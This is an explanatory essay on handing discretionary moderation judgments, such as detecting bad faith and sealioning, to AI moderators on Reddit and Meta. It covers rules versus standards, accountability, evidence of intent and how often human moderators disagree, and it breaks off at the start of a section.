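# Delegating discretionary moderation judgments, such as detecting bad faith, to AI moderators

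## Which judgments are being handed to AI moderators?

Content moderators decide which posts can stay on a website or app and which users can keep posting. Some decisions are nearly clerical, such as checking for links on a forum that forbids them. Others require judging a person's purpose, such as whether someone who keeps asking questions wants the answers, or whether an inflammatory remark is a sincere opinion or an attempt to start a fight. Bad faith, which means taking part in a discussion while concealing one's real purpose, is among the hardest things for a moderator to judge.

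Software has done much of the clerical part of moderation for years, and platforms now use it for some of the harder part too. An AI moderator is any automated system that decides or recommends what happens to a post or a user. This includes both word filters and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### One comment, from report to appeal

A member of a hypothetical nutrition forum writes that eating less salt brought her blood pressure under control. Another member asks for evidence, and she links to a trial. He asks whether she has anything more rigorous, then whether she has read the methods section, then why she seems unwilling to discuss it. She reports his sixth reply in two days, which reads "I'm only asking whether you have any evidence" and contains no insult, link or forbidden word.

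If the board is on Reddit, volunteer moderators handle her report. According to TNW (2026), Reddit has over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities. The volunteers who run each community write its rules, which differ a good deal from one community to the next. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that rules about AI-generated content were more common in large communities and in those devoted to art or celebrities, and less common in those where people go for social support.

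The report puts the comment in the "mod queue", a list of items waiting for a moderator. A volunteer reads back through the thread, perhaps asks the rest of the team, and then approves the comment, removes it or bans its author. That volunteer largely decides how much the author learns, and can remove a comment without giving a reason. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* describes a limited test of notices for posts that moderators removed without giving a reason. The notices link to the post but don't give the reason, and the test excludes comments, so the persistent questioner would not receive one. If he wants to appeal, he writes to the team that ruled against him. Reddit's paid staff, known as admins, enforce separate sitewide rules, and the company's transparency report covers the work of both groups, according to u/ailewu in *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*.

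On Facebook, Meta fills nearly every role. It writes a single set of Community Standards for all users. Reports go to an automated system or a human reviewer, and for years many of those reviewers worked for contractors such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). If a comment is removed, its author can ask an AI support assistant, launched worldwide in March 2026 (Meta, 2026), why it was removed and how to appeal. The appeal also goes to Meta. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reserved the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts for people, but it made no such promise about single removed comments. Beyond Meta's own process, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, takes up only a small selection of cases.

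### Rules, standards and discretion

The volunteer who opens the report will probably find nothing in the community's rules about asking for evidence six times, but she may well find "participate in good faith". Legal theorists distinguish between rules, which name the forbidden conduct in advance (no links), and standards, which name a quality to be judged case by case (no bad faith).

The classic account of the trade-off, legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for adjudicators judging past conduct and for people working out beforehand how to behave. People are more likely to follow a rule when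 they can easily find out what it requires.

Suppose a moderation team needs 20 hours to draft a precise rule about repeated questioning and one minute to apply it to each case. A standard such as "Participate in good faith" takes an hour to agree on and ten minutes to apply to each case. The rule takes 19 hours longer to write but saves nine minutes per case, so it saves time overall from the 127th case onward. A small forum may never see that many cases and can manage with standards, but a platform with millions of cases has good reason to prefer rules.

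A language model eliminates those nine minutes by applying the standard in seconds, so even the largest platform can afford to enforce "no bad faith" as written. This is a large part of the economic case for giving such judgments to AI. But one of Kaplow's costs remains, because a member who wonders whether a sixth question is one too many still finds out only after posting it.

Kaplow also warned against confusing the distinction between rules and standards with the one between simple and complex laws. A rule can be intricate, such as "No more than five requests for evidence to the same person in 48 hours", which a moderator could apply by counting. But this rule would catch a graduate student who really wants to understand the trial, and miss a heckler who stops at five. Lawyers call the first fault overinclusiveness and the second underinclusiveness, and a team that dislikes both will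 gradually move back towards a standard.

Among the problems moderators commonly handle, spam comes closest to being a matter of applying rules, because software can count how often an account has posted the same link. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reported that Reddit's automated systems were catching roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Counting does not cover everything, though, since Reddit also uses language models to look for what it called "highly subtle, coordinated patterns" of fake behaviour from the moment someone opens an account.

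Hate speech is harder to judge. A policy can list the groups it protects and the slurs it forbids, but someone still has to tell an attack from a quotation or a victim's description of abuse. Trolling, which is posting in order to provoke, is harder still, because one member may sincerely believe a sentence that another posts as bait. Bad faith is the hardest. No particular wording reveals it, and politeness can be part of the method, as in "sealioning", where someone relentlessly but politely asks another person for evidence while only pretending to want a discussion.

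A discretionary judgment is one that the written rule does not settle, so competent moderators can reasonably disagree. Such judgments are most common when moderators assess bad faith, but they also arise elsewhere, as when a moderator must decide whether a charity that posts its appeal in thirty communities is spamming. Some cases of bad faith are also easy to judge, such as a user who announces that he is only there to waste everyone's time.

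### Three kinds of AI moderator

AI moderators differ in what they take in, what they put out, and what people have to prepare for them.

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out | People prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | The text of a post | Match or no match, with a fixed action for each match | A list of words, phrases or patterns |
| Trained classifier | The text or image, sometimes with data about the account | A score for a category, such as 0.83 for harassment | Many labelled examples, and a threshold score for action |
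| Language model given a policy | The policy in ordinary words, the post, and any context the operator adds | A verdict, often with a written reason | The policy, and sometimes a stock of past decisions |

Reddit's long-standing Automod is largely of the first kind. If the nutrition board's moderators set it to catch the phrase "any evidence", it would remove the sixth reply along with every sincere request for a source that used the phrase.

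Developers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as harassment or as acceptable. It learns which features go with each label and scores new posts by those features. The sixth reply looks like ordinary polite conversation, so a harassment classifier would probably give it a low score and leave it up. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) both noted that satire and changes in everyday language have caused trouble for such systems.

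Only the language model can apply "participate in good faith" as written. Its verdict then depends heavily on what else the operator gives it. If it sees only the sixth reply, it has one harmless sentence to judge, and any evidence of bad faith is in the other five. The line between the second and third kinds is also less sharp than the table suggests. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in earlier appeals, much as one would train a classifier.

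Reddit's version of the third kind is Rules Hub, described in Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Volunteer moderators write a rule in plain language, and a language model judges whether a post or comment violates the rule's "intent". The moderators choose whether the system then sends the item to the mod queue, filters it, or removes it with no human involved, so they can quickly switch the AI between advising and deciding. They can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, and afterwards they can read logs of why the system acted.

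The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) compares language models with older moderation methods. The possible gains it lists include fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, improved moderation in languages that existing systems serve badly, and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. The risks include bias, hallucination (output that is fluent and false), and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. This difficulty matters most for discretionary judgments, because in all three kinds of speech the speaker's purpose differs from the literal meaning of the words.

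### What it means to answer for a decision

People on all sides of the argument over AI moderation call for accountability, and often mean little more by it than good behaviour. The political scientist Mark Bovens had the same complaint about debates over the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. In his sense, an actor is accountable to a body when the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the body can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens calls this body a "forum" (not in the sense of a discussion board), and it may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist.

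The actor must owe the explanation to a particular person or body; a public statement made whenever it suits the actor does not count. Questioning matters because the first account may be incomplete or self-serving. Judgment means that the body can approve or condemn the conduct.

Scholars have disputed whether the last part, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens held that it does, because the mere possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for the people who complain to them, and bad publicity can end a career. Transparency does not meet this definition, because publishing information supplies material that a reviewing body would need but does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

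Suppose a language model removes the sixth reply and attaches a fluent paragraph about sealioning, which gives the questioner some explanation. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that somebody can ask why the model took persistence for pretence, can find that it was wrong, and can make that finding have consequences for whoever is responsible. The model is a poor candidate for the actor in this relation because it has no post or reputation to lose, so the actor has to be the volunteer team or company that put it to work.

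### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

In the largest move to AI moderation on record, Meta announced on 19 March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta said that in early tests, AI systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before, in which scammers tried to trick people into giving away their login details. It also said that other systems cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent, and caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

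None of these results concerns trolling or sincerity in argument. Scams and impersonation involve a hidden purpose, as bad faith does, but an outside fact can settle them, such as whether the singer owns the account. No such fact can settle the case of the man asking about salt. Meta's figures are good evidence that AI can take over a great deal of moderation, but weak evidence about the discretionary part.

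By the middle of the year, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, heise reported, citing the Financial Times. The company planned to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Informants told the Financial Times that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI. Meta denied this and cited better quality.

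The reasons for the staff cuts are less clear than their size. In Barcelona the contractor Telus International laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported that Telus made the cuts in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, and that a minority union was asking a court to cancel them as retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. That dispute does not appear to be about AI. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, the journalist Dan Israel (2026) more directly linked layoffs in Ireland and Spain to the two companies' bet on AI, but he added that they were also moving some of the work elsewhere. Meta cut its own workforce by 8,000 in May 2026, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* noted that the cuts reached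 the integrity teams, which handle problems such as hate speech and coordinated disinformation.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's summary of their account in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Teams had also shrunk or vanished, and it had become harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. Meta rejected the criticism, citing tests in which its systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people, and said that users could still appeal. The employees spoke anonymously, and their complaints do not establish an error rate. But the complaints concern the kinds of cases for which an average over all violations is least informative.

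Reddit has moved more slowly. It tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and by August 2026 had opened it to newly created ones, with a wider release planned for later that year. Android Authority reported that Reddit did not consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to TNW, Reddit had promised not to change current enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

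Meta has said that people will continue to handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions". Decisions to disable an account or report someone to the police are easy to recognize as belonging in that group. A polite request for evidence does not look nuanced or high-stakes when it arrives, so a person will review it only if someone or some system first notices that it might be.

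## Why is bad faith hard to establish from a conversation?

A volunteer might suspect the man in the salt thread of sealioning, a term that comes from a September 2014 episode of David Malki's comic strip *Wondermark*. In it, a woman tells a friend that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion overhears and politely asks her for evidence of anything a sea lion has ever done to her. He follows her home and keeps asking while she tries to sleep and eat breakfast. When she objects, he says that he has been polite throughout and that she has been rude.

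The strip appeared during Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Some participants sent death threats. Others swarmed anyone who had criticised the campaign with innocent-looking questions, and people named them after the strip's sea lion. By October, Malki had remarked on Wondermark that "sea lion" had become a verb.

### What a transcript can show

The researcher Amy Johnson gave a fuller definition of sealioning for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2017. In her definition, sealioners often ask about basic or tangential points, or things they could easily look up, and they aim to exhaust the other person's patience and make that person look unreasonable. A moderator who has only the thread can check whether the questions fit this description, but not whether the person asking them has that aim.

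| Part of the definition | What the thread shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | How many requests he made, and how quickly | Whether curiosity or spite keeps him going |
| Ignoring answers | Whether his next post takes up anything she wrote | Whether he read her answer, or could open the link |
| Politeness | His wording | Whether the politeness is a tactic |
| Ignorance of the subject | His claim not to know | Whether he does know |
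| Purpose | Nothing directly | Whether he wants an answer or wants her to lose her temper |

Anyone can count a person's requests and compare each one with the answer before it. But the definition of bad-faith questioning must also include feigned ignorance and purpose, which depend on what the person knows and intends. A definition that mentioned only persistence and politeness would fit a keen student just as well.

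### One thread, two questioners

In a fuller version of the salt thread, eight posts follow the woman's original comment. She writes two of them. In the first, she links to the trial. In the second, after the man asks about the methods section, she replies that everything she knows is in the link and that she would rather leave it there. The next morning he asks why she seems unwilling to discuss it and adds in a separate post that he can't tell who took part in the trial. Then he writes the post she reports, "I'm only asking whether you have any evidence".

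Suppose his doctor told him last week that his blood pressure was too high. He opened the link and found a two-sentence summary and a paywall. He has read that a single trial proves little, so by "more rigorous" he means a review that pools many trials. He mentions the methods section because he can't see it and hopes she can. Her reply feels dismissive to him, so his next post is hurt and graceless. By the end he is asking, clumsily, for evidence that would apply to someone like him.

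Suppose instead that he never opened the link. He asks for something more rigorous no matter what she cites, because he can always imagine a better source. By asking about methods, he implies that she needs a qualification to talk about her own blood pressure. Her withdrawal suits him, since he can now ask in front of the whole board why she won't discuss it. In his last post he writes as if she had never linked to the trial, and he will report her if she snaps at him.

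Both stories fit all eight posts, but the thread is still some evidence of bad faith, because a sealioner is more likely than a sincere person to produce one like it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 persistent questioners are sealioners. If half of the sealioners and one in ten of the 950 sincere questioners produce a thread like this, there will be 25 threads from sealioners and 95 from sincere people. Only about 21 per cent of the threads would then come from sealioners, and a moderator who removed the questioner's posts every time would be wrong in roughly four cases out of five. These figures are invented, and a real moderator wouldn't know the true ones. But whenever sincere questioners greatly outnumber sealioners, even suspicious behaviour will come mostly from sincere people.

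### Evidence from outside the thread

To do better, the moderator needs more evidence. Suppose she finds that he has asked four other members the same question and that each of them answered it. If, among people with such threads, this is eight times as common for sealioners as for sincere people, the odds that he is a sealioner rise from 25:95 to 200:95, a probability of about 68 per cent. She would still be wrong about one time in three if she judged him to be one.

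The poster's account history might tell the moderator more. In *On the concept of "good faith"*, the moderators of the Boing Boing discussion board wrote that they can judge a poster's sincerity only with enough history, by examining how the poster has acted and whether their positions stay consistent. They called this probably the most time-consuming and difficult part of moderation. This method also works worst for newcomers, who have no history. In the salt case, the post that would clear the poster may be one about his diagnosis, written for a support group on another board. To judge him fairly, the moderator would have to read medical information that he never meant her to see.

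Searching the rest of the nutrition board for the same question is less intrusive, because she doesn't have to read anything else he has written. Extending the search to other sites is more intrusive, since she might have to connect accounts he has deliberately kept separate.

Observing how he reacts to a full answer doesn't intrude on his privacy at all. In *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment*, the philosopher Martha Claeys (2024) treats it as one telling sign of a sealioner that he refuses to acknowledge clear information and repeats the question with small variations. But somebody has to write the full answer, and a sealioner wants to take up the woman's time. A moderator could write it instead, perhaps by linking to a free review of the research and asking him what remains unclear. If he then asks for something more rigorous, the moderator has learned a good deal. Thanks would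 be weaker evidence, because a sealioner can thank the moderator and start again in another thread, while a sincere sceptic may read the review closely and still find it unconvincing.

Software makes it easier to search through a user's history. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) recommended that language models retrieve relevant context, including a user's past interactions, while judging a post. They also acknowledged that more context raises privacy concerns. A volunteer reads through someone's history only when a case bothers her, but an AI moderator could do it for every reported comment, and most of those comments come from people who have done nothing wrong.

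### Does sincerity excuse the questioner?

Claeys disagrees with the moderator's assumption that a sincere man should go unpunished. She starts from the legal scholar Anita Bernstein's definition of harassment as unwelcome conduct with "the purpose or effect of creating a hostile environment". Under this definition, unwelcome conduct that has this effect is harassment even if that was not its purpose.

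Claeys's main example is a 2020 Belgian television interview with Sachli Gholamalizad, a Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright. The host repeatedly asked whether Gholamalizad's experiences of racism were real and how much of them she might have imagined. He was calm and friendly, and by Claeys's account he wanted to bring those experiences to light. But he asked Gholamalizad to prove something well documented and kept doubting her after she answered. He thanked her for changing his views, then made ignorant remarks about other kinds of discrimination. Gholamalizad could keep answering and tire herself out, or refuse and look as though she had no case. Meanwhile, the time for discussing her films ran out.

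Claeys calls this harassment because the host should have known better. She uses the philosopher José Medina's idea of culpable ignorance, which holds that people can be to blame for not knowing something when evidence is readily available, and more so the more evidence there is. Claeys would not have called it harassment if the host had asked one such question, listened and moved on. She also uses "bad faith" in the existentialist sense of Jean-Paul Sartre and Lewis Gordon, for whom it means lying to oneself or fleeing from unwelcome truths. Someone can do that without hiding a purpose from anyone else.

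Her account takes the target's complaint seriously, since the woman on the nutrition board lost two days of peace regardless of what the man intended. Malki later described what he was criticizing in similar terms, as the idea that any patient stranger is entitled to as much of a person's attention as he wants.

This standard helps a moderator less than it seems to, however. She no longer has to discover the man's purpose, but she has to decide what he ought to have known about salt and whether a link to one trial was answer enough. Competent moderators could disagree about both. Claeys contrasts the television host with a feminist who writes to a game developer out of real concern about the industry's ethics, and whose questions are not harassment. Claeys concedes that such cases are harder to assess in real life and asks readers to suppose, for the sake of argument, that they can tell the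 writer is sincere, which a moderator can't take for granted.

The journalist Jesse Singal argues in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right* that calling someone a sea lion accuses them of bad faith, which is usually hard to prove because nobody can look inside another person's head. In his experience, people use the word to escape criticism of controversial things they have said in public, so the accuser is often the one acting in bad faith. Singal also sides with the sea lion in the comic that gave rise to the term, because the woman has wished away an entire species and the sea lion politely asks her why. He thinks the joke would have worked if she had merely disliked a superhero film.

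Malki had already answered readers who saw the woman in the comic as a bigot. In Wondermark's *2014 Errata*, he explained that the sea lion stands for people who behave in a certain way, and that objecting to behaviour people choose is nothing like prejudice. That settles what the comic meant, but Singal mainly worries about who gets to use the word and against whom. He relies on his own experience and doesn't count how often people misuse it. A moderator should still keep his concern in mind. The woman on the nutrition board made a health claim in public, and her report would spare her from defending it. Someone who keeps asking for evidence there may be protecting other readers from bad advice.

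A moderator of another discussion forum, ruling on one member's use of the term "sealioning", agreed that patterns of conversation need names but objected that this one conflated two things: pressing an argument on someone who has not agreed to have it, and caring more about reasons than about feelings. A forum devoted to argument may want to discourage the first and encourage the second. The moderator also noted that the sea lion's worst offence in the comic, following the woman into her house, has no equivalent in a public comment thread.

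Sincere people can also ask the kind of persistent questions associated with sealioning, which means feigning curiosity to wear someone down. In *What are the mod rules against sealioning and/or mentioning it?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one member said that when he seems to be "just asking questions" he is seriously considering the other view and testing whether it holds up, as law schools do with the Socratic method. Another member thought sealioning was hard to moderate because the moderator has to gather the context and then infer intent.

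### Policies that mention intent, data that leave it out

Platforms still refer to intent in their rules. Wang and colleagues collected examples from policies in force in May 2024. Twitter's rules on hateful groups applied to groups that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. TikTok's definition of hate speech included content that "intends to" attack people because of attributes such as race or religion. Instagram might allow users to share hate speech to challenge it, but asked them to make that intention clear.

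The researchers then examined the data that developers had given their software. They searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, as well as an existing catalogue of datasets and citations, and found 42 papers published between 2016 and 2024 that presented datasets of online abuse. For each paper, they checked the instructions to annotators, the people who label the examples. The instructions mentioned intent in 20 of the 42 papers. Annotators saw some context, such as the surrounding conversation or account details, in 15 papers, and had to identify the target of the abuse in 14. Only three papers met all three conditions.

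Even the figure of 20 makes the field look better than it is, because a single mention of intent anywhere in the instructions or definitions was enough to count. Annotators who must consider intent have to guess at it when they see only one isolated sentence.

The detection systems did not have much more information to work with. Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on abuse detection from 2013 to early 2024, looking for ten kinds of information beyond the basic text, including account data, the surrounding conversation and the platform's own rules. Account data was the most common, but only 16 papers used it, and only two used the platform's policy or rules. Three systems used six of the ten kinds, and none used more.

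These counts concern hate speech and cyberbullying, which tend to involve hostile language, so sealioning is probably harder to detect. They also stop in early 2024 and mostly describe trained classifiers. A newer language model can read a whole thread along with the policy, but the survey doesn't show how well it would judge intent. The older labels still matter where companies train language models on past human decisions, as Meta has done, because the reviewers' oversights carry over to the models.

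Wang and colleagues warned that annotators could agree less when they see more context, because people interpret it according to their own backgrounds and biases, though a lack of context also causes some disagreements. A developer who values high agreement therefore has a reason to keep the context short, even if the labels are then weak evidence of intent.

The researchers' most unusual proposal is for the platform to ask users about their purpose when they are about to post or share certain kinds of content. The researchers argued that the answers could be reliable evidence for moderators, and that the question would give users a moment to think. Research they cited found that prompts, warnings and similar obstacles can reduce offensive language and the sharing of misinformation. This supports the hope that people will reflect, but it does not show that they will answer honestly.

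A sealioner asked why he is posting would say that he wants to learn. His answer could still be useful as outward evidence of intent. Wang and colleagues gave the example of a signature, which the law accepts because it can't look inside someone's mind. If the sealioner has said he wants to know whether salt affects blood pressure, a moderator can hold him to that when he ignores an answer to the question. But everyone else would have to explain themselves too. The requirement would also burden platforms whose business depends on effortless posting, which Wang and colleagues admitted was a fundamental obstacle.

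### Judging conduct instead

A forum could stop trying to judge motives. The nutrition board might adopt this rule: "Once a member has answered your request for evidence or said she would rather stop, do not ask her again in that thread unless you quote her answer and say what it leaves open." The man's second post would have broken this rule, which, unlike a cap on the number of questions, takes account of the member's reply.

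The rule is unfair to him if he is the newly diagnosed patient, who had a good reason to ask for another source because he hit a paywall but didn't mention it. A sealioner who reads the rule carefully can also get around it. In each post, he quotes one line of the trial's summary and finds fault with it, asking who counts as an adult, why the trial lasted only twelve weeks, or whether anyone weighed the salt. Every post follows the rule, but by the tenth the woman has spent her evening on the exchange.

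The board could close this gap by treating her wish to stop as final. But then anyone could make a health claim in public and end all questioning of it with one sentence, which is a new form of Singal's complaint. As a compromise, the board could let the man keep questioning the claim in the thread as long as he stops addressing her. Other members could then take up his questions and she could ignore them, though some readers would see her silence as a concession.

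The rule's mistakes do less harm than mistakes about motive. A notice reading "You asked again without quoting her answer" is true of the patient as well as the sealioner. The patient can check it against the thread and fix the problem by writing "I can't open the link, is there a free version?" A notice accusing him of bad faith would be false, and he couldn't disprove it. This difference matters even more when an AI moderator writes the notice, because a reviewer can check a finding about conduct against the text. The advantage depends on a mild penalty, though, since a permanent ban for failing to quote would be absurd. The rule also still leaves some discretion, because people can dispute whether a bare link counts as an answer.

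Under Wikipedia's "assume good faith" guideline, as it stood in April 2024, editors were to presume that others were not deliberately trying to hurt the project, even when their actions did harm, unless there was obvious evidence to the contrary, such as vandalism. When conduct looked like bad faith, the advice was usually to "address the conduct without mentioning motives", and penalties for repeated violations applied whether or not bad faith was involved. An editor who accused someone of bad faith needed clear evidence in the form of "diffs", Wikipedia's records of what changed in an edit. Repeated accusations without such evidence could themselves count as a personal attack.

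Under the guideline's passage on copyright, Wikipedia editors should assume that a person who uploads a picture means to comply with the law, but they need not assume that he has complied. They can therefore delete the picture and still assume he meant well. On the nutrition board, a moderator could likewise remove the sixth reply while presuming that its author was sincere.

The Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions they are willing to reconsider, goes further and forbids members to accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) reproduced this rule, Rule 3, in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. Moderators had removed one comment that read, in part, "You're clearly not interested in hearing the other side." Members who doubt that someone is genuine should instead ask clarifying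 questions and, if the problem continues, message the moderators. *MoMoE* (2025), which describes an AI moderation system, still listed the rule as "No bad-faith accusation".

Boing Boing's moderators forbid members from calling someone a sealioner in the thread because, they wrote, it nearly always leads to personal attacks or off-topic arguments, or drives other people away. They want members to flag the post instead. Claeys recommends nearly the opposite, because she thinks onlookers are best placed to defeat a sealioner by seeing through his strategy and naming it publicly. If onlookers stay silent, the target faces him alone until a moderator arrives. But an onlooker can help without speculating about anyone's motives, for instance by writing "She answered that yesterday, and here is the link." One of the Straight Dope members did something similar, telling a questioner that the conversation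 was over because he was demanding long answers and dismissing them with short ones.

When Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 users of r/ChangeMyView in 2022, Rule 3 received the lowest average rating of the five rules on comments, at 3.5 out of 5, while the others each received at least 4.1. It was also the rule that the fewest users recognised. The researchers suggested that members might think it unnecessary. The rule also advises users who suspect bad faith to respond with polite questions, which is how a sealioner behaves.

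r/ChangeMyView still makes some judgments about states of mind. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) quoted its rule for people who start a discussion as "You must personally hold the view and be open to it changing." According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), posters had to "demonstrate that they are open to it changing" and be willing to start talking within three hours. Moderators can't observe openness directly, but they can look for a demonstration of it in the thread. A stubborn poster who answers his critics carefully will pass, and he may still give them the discussion they came for.

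Stuart Johnson, who moderated there for several years, removed at least hundreds of comments under one of the community's conduct rules. Johnson wrote that the rule's worst feature was that it "rewards aloofness and punishes sincerity", but that this was worth accepting to prevent flame wars. Sealioning makes the problem worse, because a sealioner takes care to stay calm. If the woman on the nutrition board finally tells him to get lost, her comment is the one that breaks a rule against rudeness.

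## How often do human moderators disagree, and about what?

A volunteer moderator who bans someone for bad faith, such as the man in the salt thread, usually decides alone, and most of her colleagues never look at the case. Researchers have tried to measure how often those colleagues would have decided differently, either by searching moderation records for reversed decisions or by asking several moderators to judge the same comments. Public records from Reddit contain few cases in which one human moderator clearly overruled another. But when moderators judge the same comments separately, they disagree on roughly one in seven to one in four of them.

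### What the logs record

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. Each had invited an account that makes its log public. The researchers kept only approvals and removals, 4,272,178 in all, covering about 3.7 million comments. They discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, in case language models had changed how people moderated.

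The researchers counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions on the same comment. In their example, Automod removes a comment because of a word in it, a person restores it, and another person removes it again. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54 per cent of all actions.

The paper rounds this to "one in seven" cases, but the figure is a share of actions. Most comments receive only one action, while a disputed comment receives at least two, so the 578,251 disputed actions involve at most about 289,000 comments. That is about 8 per cent of the total, or one in thirteen.

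Alipour and colleagues also give two figures for how many disputes were between people, and these are hard to reconcile. They report that 53.86 per cent of disputed actions (311,465) belong to cases involving only human moderators. But when they sort the disputed sequences by who acted first and last, 87 per cent start with a bot and end with a person, only 7.79 per cent start with one person and end with another, and the rest end with a bot.

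A dispute involving only people must begin and end with a person, so such disputes make up at most 7.79 per cent of the sequences. They could contain over half of the actions only if moderators had approved and removed the same comment more than 27 times in an average case. The 53.86 per cent figure is more likely the share of disputed actions that people took across all kinds of cases. Based on the sequences, that share would be about 52 per cent if each disputed case had exactly two actions.

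Most of the logged disputes are cases of a person correcting software. In 93 per cent of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed a comment and a person immediately approved it. One filter treated "europoor", a joking word for a hard-up European, as a racial slur. Another, which enforced a ban on transgender topics, matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". These cases are good evidence of how badly word filters work, but little evidence of whether two people would agree on a hard case. The disputes that began and ended with a person involve at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The sequences that a bot started also include an unknown number of disputes between people.

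Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision tended to have served longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues found joining dates for 465 of the 783 human moderators and compared 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions. The moderator who reversed the decision was on average 51 days more senior, give or take two weeks. The researchers attribute this to a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct less experienced colleagues.

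That may be so, but 51 days is a small gap among moderators, some of whom joined in 2012. The researchers also treated the last decision in each case as correct, so a moderator who reversed a colleague was counted as right unless someone later reversed her. Long service could simply make moderators more willing to overrule others. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), an ethnography of the volunteer moderators of the history forum r/AskHistorians, includes a case in which people disagreed over a moderation decision, and describes moderators navigating "multiple layers of power".

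The log also omits much disagreement, because it records a dispute only when a second moderator acts. If a colleague notices the ban in the salt thread, thinks it unfair and lets it stand, the case counts as undisputed. Many mistakes by filters also count as undisputed. In political communities, Automod removed comments containing the word "idiot", even from someone who was describing himself, and human moderators rarely reversed these removals.

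Teams also settle some disagreements in private before anyone acts, and some moderators avoid hard cases. Moderators who tried the panel-review system in *Venire* (2024), by Koshy, Choi and colleagues, said it let them act on everything in the queue instead of "leaving the complicated stuff for someone else".

Other features of the data could have raised or lowered the figure. The communities were mostly political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and probably have more to argue about than most hobby forums. All of them had also chosen to publish their logs, and moderators may take more care when they know that anyone can check their decisions. The researchers separated people from bots only approximately, by looking for strings such as "auto" and "bot" in usernames, so some human moderators may have been counted as bots.

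### Trolling, brigading and complaints about moderators

Alipour and colleagues used the reasons recorded in the log to find out what the disputes were about. Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a reason they could interpret. They grouped 29,000 different wordings into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster by hand to a type of rule. They then excluded comments that were in the log only because a moderator was reviewing the whole thread.

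Trolling made up almost 10 per cent of the disputed cases but only 5 per cent of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group from one community enters another to disrupt it, also took up a larger share of the disputed cases. Comments about suicide made up 1.5 per cent of the disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Formatting problems made up almost 11 per cent of the undisputed cases and rarely caused a dispute, since anyone can check whether a title is too long. Moderators seldom disputed spam removals either, even though software finds most spam by keyword.

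This is roughly what one would expect if moderators disagree more when they have to judge a person's purpose. But these percentages show what the disputes were about, not how likely moderators are to dispute a given trolling case. If 8 per cent of the cases with a recorded reason were disputed, the figures would imply that moderators disputed about 15 per cent of trolling cases.

The comparison also counts corrections of bots together with disputes between people. A filter that looks for trolling by keyword will make many mistakes, and the people who reverse them may agree with one another about what trolling is. The logs support the claim that trolling is hard for the whole system of people and filters to judge, but they are weaker evidence that experienced moderators disagree about it.

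The researchers sorted the disputed comments by wording and found some subjects that a list of rules would not suggest. Many of the comments were complaints about moderators, bans or Reddit itself. Others came from members trying to keep order themselves, as in "Y'all's can't behave". A moderator ruling on a complaint about moderators is judging a critic of her own team, and her colleagues may reasonably differ on how much criticism to tolerate.

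### Asking moderators to judge the same comments

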